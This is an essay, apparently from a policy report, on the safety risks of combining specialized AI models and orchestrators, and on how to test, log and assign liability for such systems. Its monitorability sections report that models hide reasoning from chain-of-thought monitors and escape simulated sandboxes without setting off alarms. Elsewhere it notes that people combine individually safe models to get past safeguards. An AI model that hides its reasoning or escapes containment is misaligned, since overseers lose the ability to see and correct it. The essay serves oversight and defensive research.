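No evaluator could run this many tests, but most would be unnecessary. Two models can't combine their abilities unless something connects them, such as a program, a shared database or a person. Each must also contribute something the task needs. If a harmful task has two parts, and three of the 20 models can do the first part while two others can do the second, only six of the 190 pairs need testing. Testers can find those six by testing each model alone on each part, provided they have worked out what the parts are.

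Combining models also adds more capability for some kinds of model than for others. Two adapted versions of the same general model share most of their knowledge, so pairing them adds little, and testing either one shows much of what the pair can do. Truly narrow models are easier to test one at a time, but those tests show less of what the models could do together.

An orchestrator, which hands out the parts of a task, narrows the search further. If 19 specialists exchange information only through one orchestrator, testers can give the orchestrator access to all 19 and see what the whole system can do. But this test could miss a capability, because a smaller set of specialists might succeed where the full set fails. Li and colleagues found that most general models did worse when they had tools from every field.

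The orchestrator's records also show which specialists people use together, so testers can start with those. But a rare combination may be more dangerous than a common one. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) suggests also looking at what the services do. A system that organizes food production would normally call services for cooking and delivery, so a call to one that deals with poisons should trigger a warning. Neither method would detect someone who copies one model's answers into another by hand, or who runs a private orchestrator with open models.

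### The argument for AI services

Drexler's report is the fullest statement of the view that specialization makes AI safer. He expected general intelligence to come from coordinated AI services, each with a bounded job, such as translating text or criticizing another service's plan. No single system would need broad aims of its own.

He gave several reasons why such a collection should be easier to control than one general agent. A service can't pass on information it never received, so developers can limit it by controlling its inputs. Optimizing a service strongly for one job should also remove abilities the job doesn't need, because they take up computing time. People could monitor the information passing between services without understanding how each service works internally. They could also set services to compete with or check one another, which makes a shared plan less likely.

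*RL-as-a-Service will outcompete AGI companies (and that's good)* argues that today's models trained on defined tasks already do what their users and creators want, whereas a future system with open-ended tasks might not. The essay accepts that people could misuse specialized models, and that combining them may create or assist a general intelligence.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) start from a similar picture of the future but find it more worrying. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, they argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills. In their example, an orchestrator has to produce a financial report. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and a third writes code to analyze trends. The orchestrator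 combines their work into a report that no single agent could have produced.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) adds that combining systems can remove the limits that made each one safe. In its example from reinforcement learning, a component that only chooses the next action can learn to plan far ahead when paired with one that only judges how well things are going. The paper also cites research showing that people can overcome safeguards and cause harm by combining models that were individually judged safe.

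There is much less evidence that general intelligence can arise from a network than there is for misuse. Hammond and colleagues call their discussion speculative, and in February 2025 they knew of no case in which advanced AI agents had formed a collective agent, or in which any collective agent posed an obvious risk. Part of the case for a patchwork is also out of date. Tomašev and colleagues observed that most models could not complete software tasks longer than about three hours. Single models have improved a great deal since, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has broken into a web browser after working on it for more than a day. The better single models become, the less likely general ability is to appear first in a network of weaker ones, although a network could still have abilities that none of its members has.

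### Narrow services and broad aims

Whether services are bounded depends on how developers build them. Drexler wrote his report before OpenAI released GPT-2, when a system that did one job usually could do little else. Weather and protein models still fit his description, but adapted language models mostly don't. The materials science model kept its general skills, so optimization evidently doesn't remove other abilities when a developer wants to keep them.

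A developer can still restrict which inputs an adapted model receives and which tools it can use. These restrictions limit what the service can do, but only while they hold. If the model's weights are public, anyone can run it without the restrictions.

Recent evidence has weakened the claim that models trained on defined tasks already do what people want. Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will behave as intended, and cites recent incidents, including one during the institute's own testing.

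To divide a task sensibly, an orchestrator has to know what the whole task is for, which weakens the idea that no system needs broad aims. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler himself warns that a model specialized in orchestration could direct enormous AI resources while having minimal capabilities of its own. A tester who examined such a model in isolation would find little to worry about. He proposes filtering dangerous knowledge out of the orchestrator's training data and giving the orchestrator only selective access to outside services.

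Harmful aims might also arise without an orchestrator. Hammond and colleagues imagine a social network where some moderation bots increase user engagement and others filter out unwanted content. Together, the bots might steadily shift users' political views, although nobody gave any of them that goal. Treating the group as if it had a political aim could then be useful for predicting what it does.

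In 2019, Drexler wrote that linked services might develop risky, agent-like behavior that nobody intended, and called for further study. He thought developers could avoid such designs more easily than they could control a single self-modifying agent. Tomašev and colleagues partly agree that a system of many agents may prove "more governable" than a single AGI. Regulators could set rules for the exchanges between agents, which are easier to observe than the processing inside a model. Both views therefore depend on overseers being able to see those exchanges.

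### What an overseer can see

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. For a single model, much of that evidence is the reasoning it writes down as it works. In December 2026, AISI reported that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind that finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some of these properties are weakening faster than they anticipated.

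Models can now solve much harder problems without writing out their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without visible working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only problems that would take about six. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

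*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, offers similar evidence. Models that predict text better can do more reasoning without writing it out, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can give them more control over what they write. The study calls its measures of these abilities imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up.

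Dividing work among several models would make some of the hidden steps visible, because one model has to tell another what it needs.

| What an overseer wants to know | One general model | Several models with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| How the task was divided | Only what the model writes down | The orchestrator's requests show it |
| Intermediate results | Only what the model writes down | Visible when one model passes them to another |
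| How each result was reached | Increasingly hidden | Increasingly hidden inside each capable model |
| Who holds the records | Usually one company | Possibly several companies |

This advantage is limited because a message contains only what a model passed on, which may leave out how it reached the result or what else it found. An overseer who reads only the messages is in much the same position as a monitor that sees a model's actions but not its reasoning.

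AISI tested a monitor of that kind by having models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The Mythos model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. A plan that several models have to carry out together would probably also take many steps and leave more evidence, but this is only an inference because AISI tested single models.

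People may also become unable to read the messages. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler expects models to switch from exchanging text to lists of numbers taken from their internal processing, which carry meaning more efficiently. Developers would then have to choose between speed and a record that people can read. In his 2019 report, he suggested training another model to extract particular kinds of information from such numbers, but noted that this works for representations that are hard to read, not for ones designed to mislead.

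Even readable messages can be too numerous for people to check. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to interact far too often for human overseers to follow, so other AI systems would have to do most of the reading. A monitor would need to see the whole exchange, because one that judged each message separately could miss a harmful task whose individual steps all look ordinary.

### Testing, logging and sharing reports

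The company that assembles a system is best placed to test it, because it chooses the models and tools. Its testers could give the same task to each model alone and then to the whole system. If the best single model succeeds in 5% of attempts and the system in 40%, the combination adds 35 percentage points. Testers should also try the best general model already on the market. If it succeeds in 60% of attempts, the new system adds little danger from people who can already use that model.

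Updating any part of a combined system can change how the whole system behaves. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a network's abilities could jump when someone introduces an orchestrator better at choosing and directing specialists. A new orchestrator should therefore trigger a new test even if none of the specialists has changed.

A company can't test its system against every outside agent it will meet. Hammond and colleagues suggest that developers whose agents are likely to interact may need to test them together, but worry that companies would be reluctant to reveal commercial secrets. Government institutes such as AISI could run joint tests and keep each company's information confidential, if the developers agreed to take part.

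Whoever runs the orchestrator should also keep the logs. Tomašev and colleagues recommend a standard log format that records prompts, tool calls and the state of the environment as well as final outputs. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterward. Such logs would help most with monitoring and investigation.

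An operator can make its logs hard to alter by including in each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it. Anyone who changed an old entry would then have to recalculate every later code, and an outside auditor who regularly received the latest code could detect the change. This protects what the operator recorded, but it can't show that the operator recorded everything. The orchestrator would also have no record of agents contacting one another directly, so each agent's owner would need to keep records too.

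Developers also need to share incident reports, because each may see only part of a failure. Suppose one company's booking model writes dates in an unusual format, and another company's payment model reads them as new orders and charges customers twice. Each company could check its own model and find nothing obviously wrong. Tomašev and colleagues propose shared centers for tracking incidents and vulnerabilities, open only to vetted people and approved monitoring systems so that attackers can't exploit the reports.

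A government agency or an industry body would probably have to run such a center. Hammond and colleagues expect private companies to invest too little in tools for incident reporting, since other companies get much of the benefit. Many makers of small specialized models would fall outside the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents. Extending that duty to these makers would give investigators more complete information. Small firms could file simpler reports, as Tomašev and colleagues recommend.

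### Who would be liable

Assigning legal responsibility is harder than any of these tasks. Hammond and colleagues point out that if neither the developer nor the user of an agent intended a harm or should have expected it, perhaps nobody is liable. When several agents are involved, a court must also divide the blame. One existing answer is joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover the full amount from any responsible party. The parties then settle their shares among themselves. Tomašev and colleagues compare a group of agents to a corporation, which the law can hold liable as a whole instead of dividing the blame among its employees.

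For a system with an orchestrator, the company that sells or runs the system is the natural equivalent of the corporation. It chose the combination, could have tested it and holds the logs. Makers of the individual models should still be responsible for accurately describing what their models can do. If the makers alone were liable, the company combining the models would have little reason to test the result.

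This arrangement fails when agents find and hire one another in an open market, because nobody chose the combination. Tomašev and colleagues would require every agent to have a permanent identity tied to a verified legal owner, and insurance priced according to the agent's risk. Safety checks cost money and slow agents down, so careful owners could lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that customers will pay more for certified agents, but admit that the risks of complex tasks are often hard to estimate in advance. Insurers would have the same difficulty pricing insurance for an untested combination of agents.
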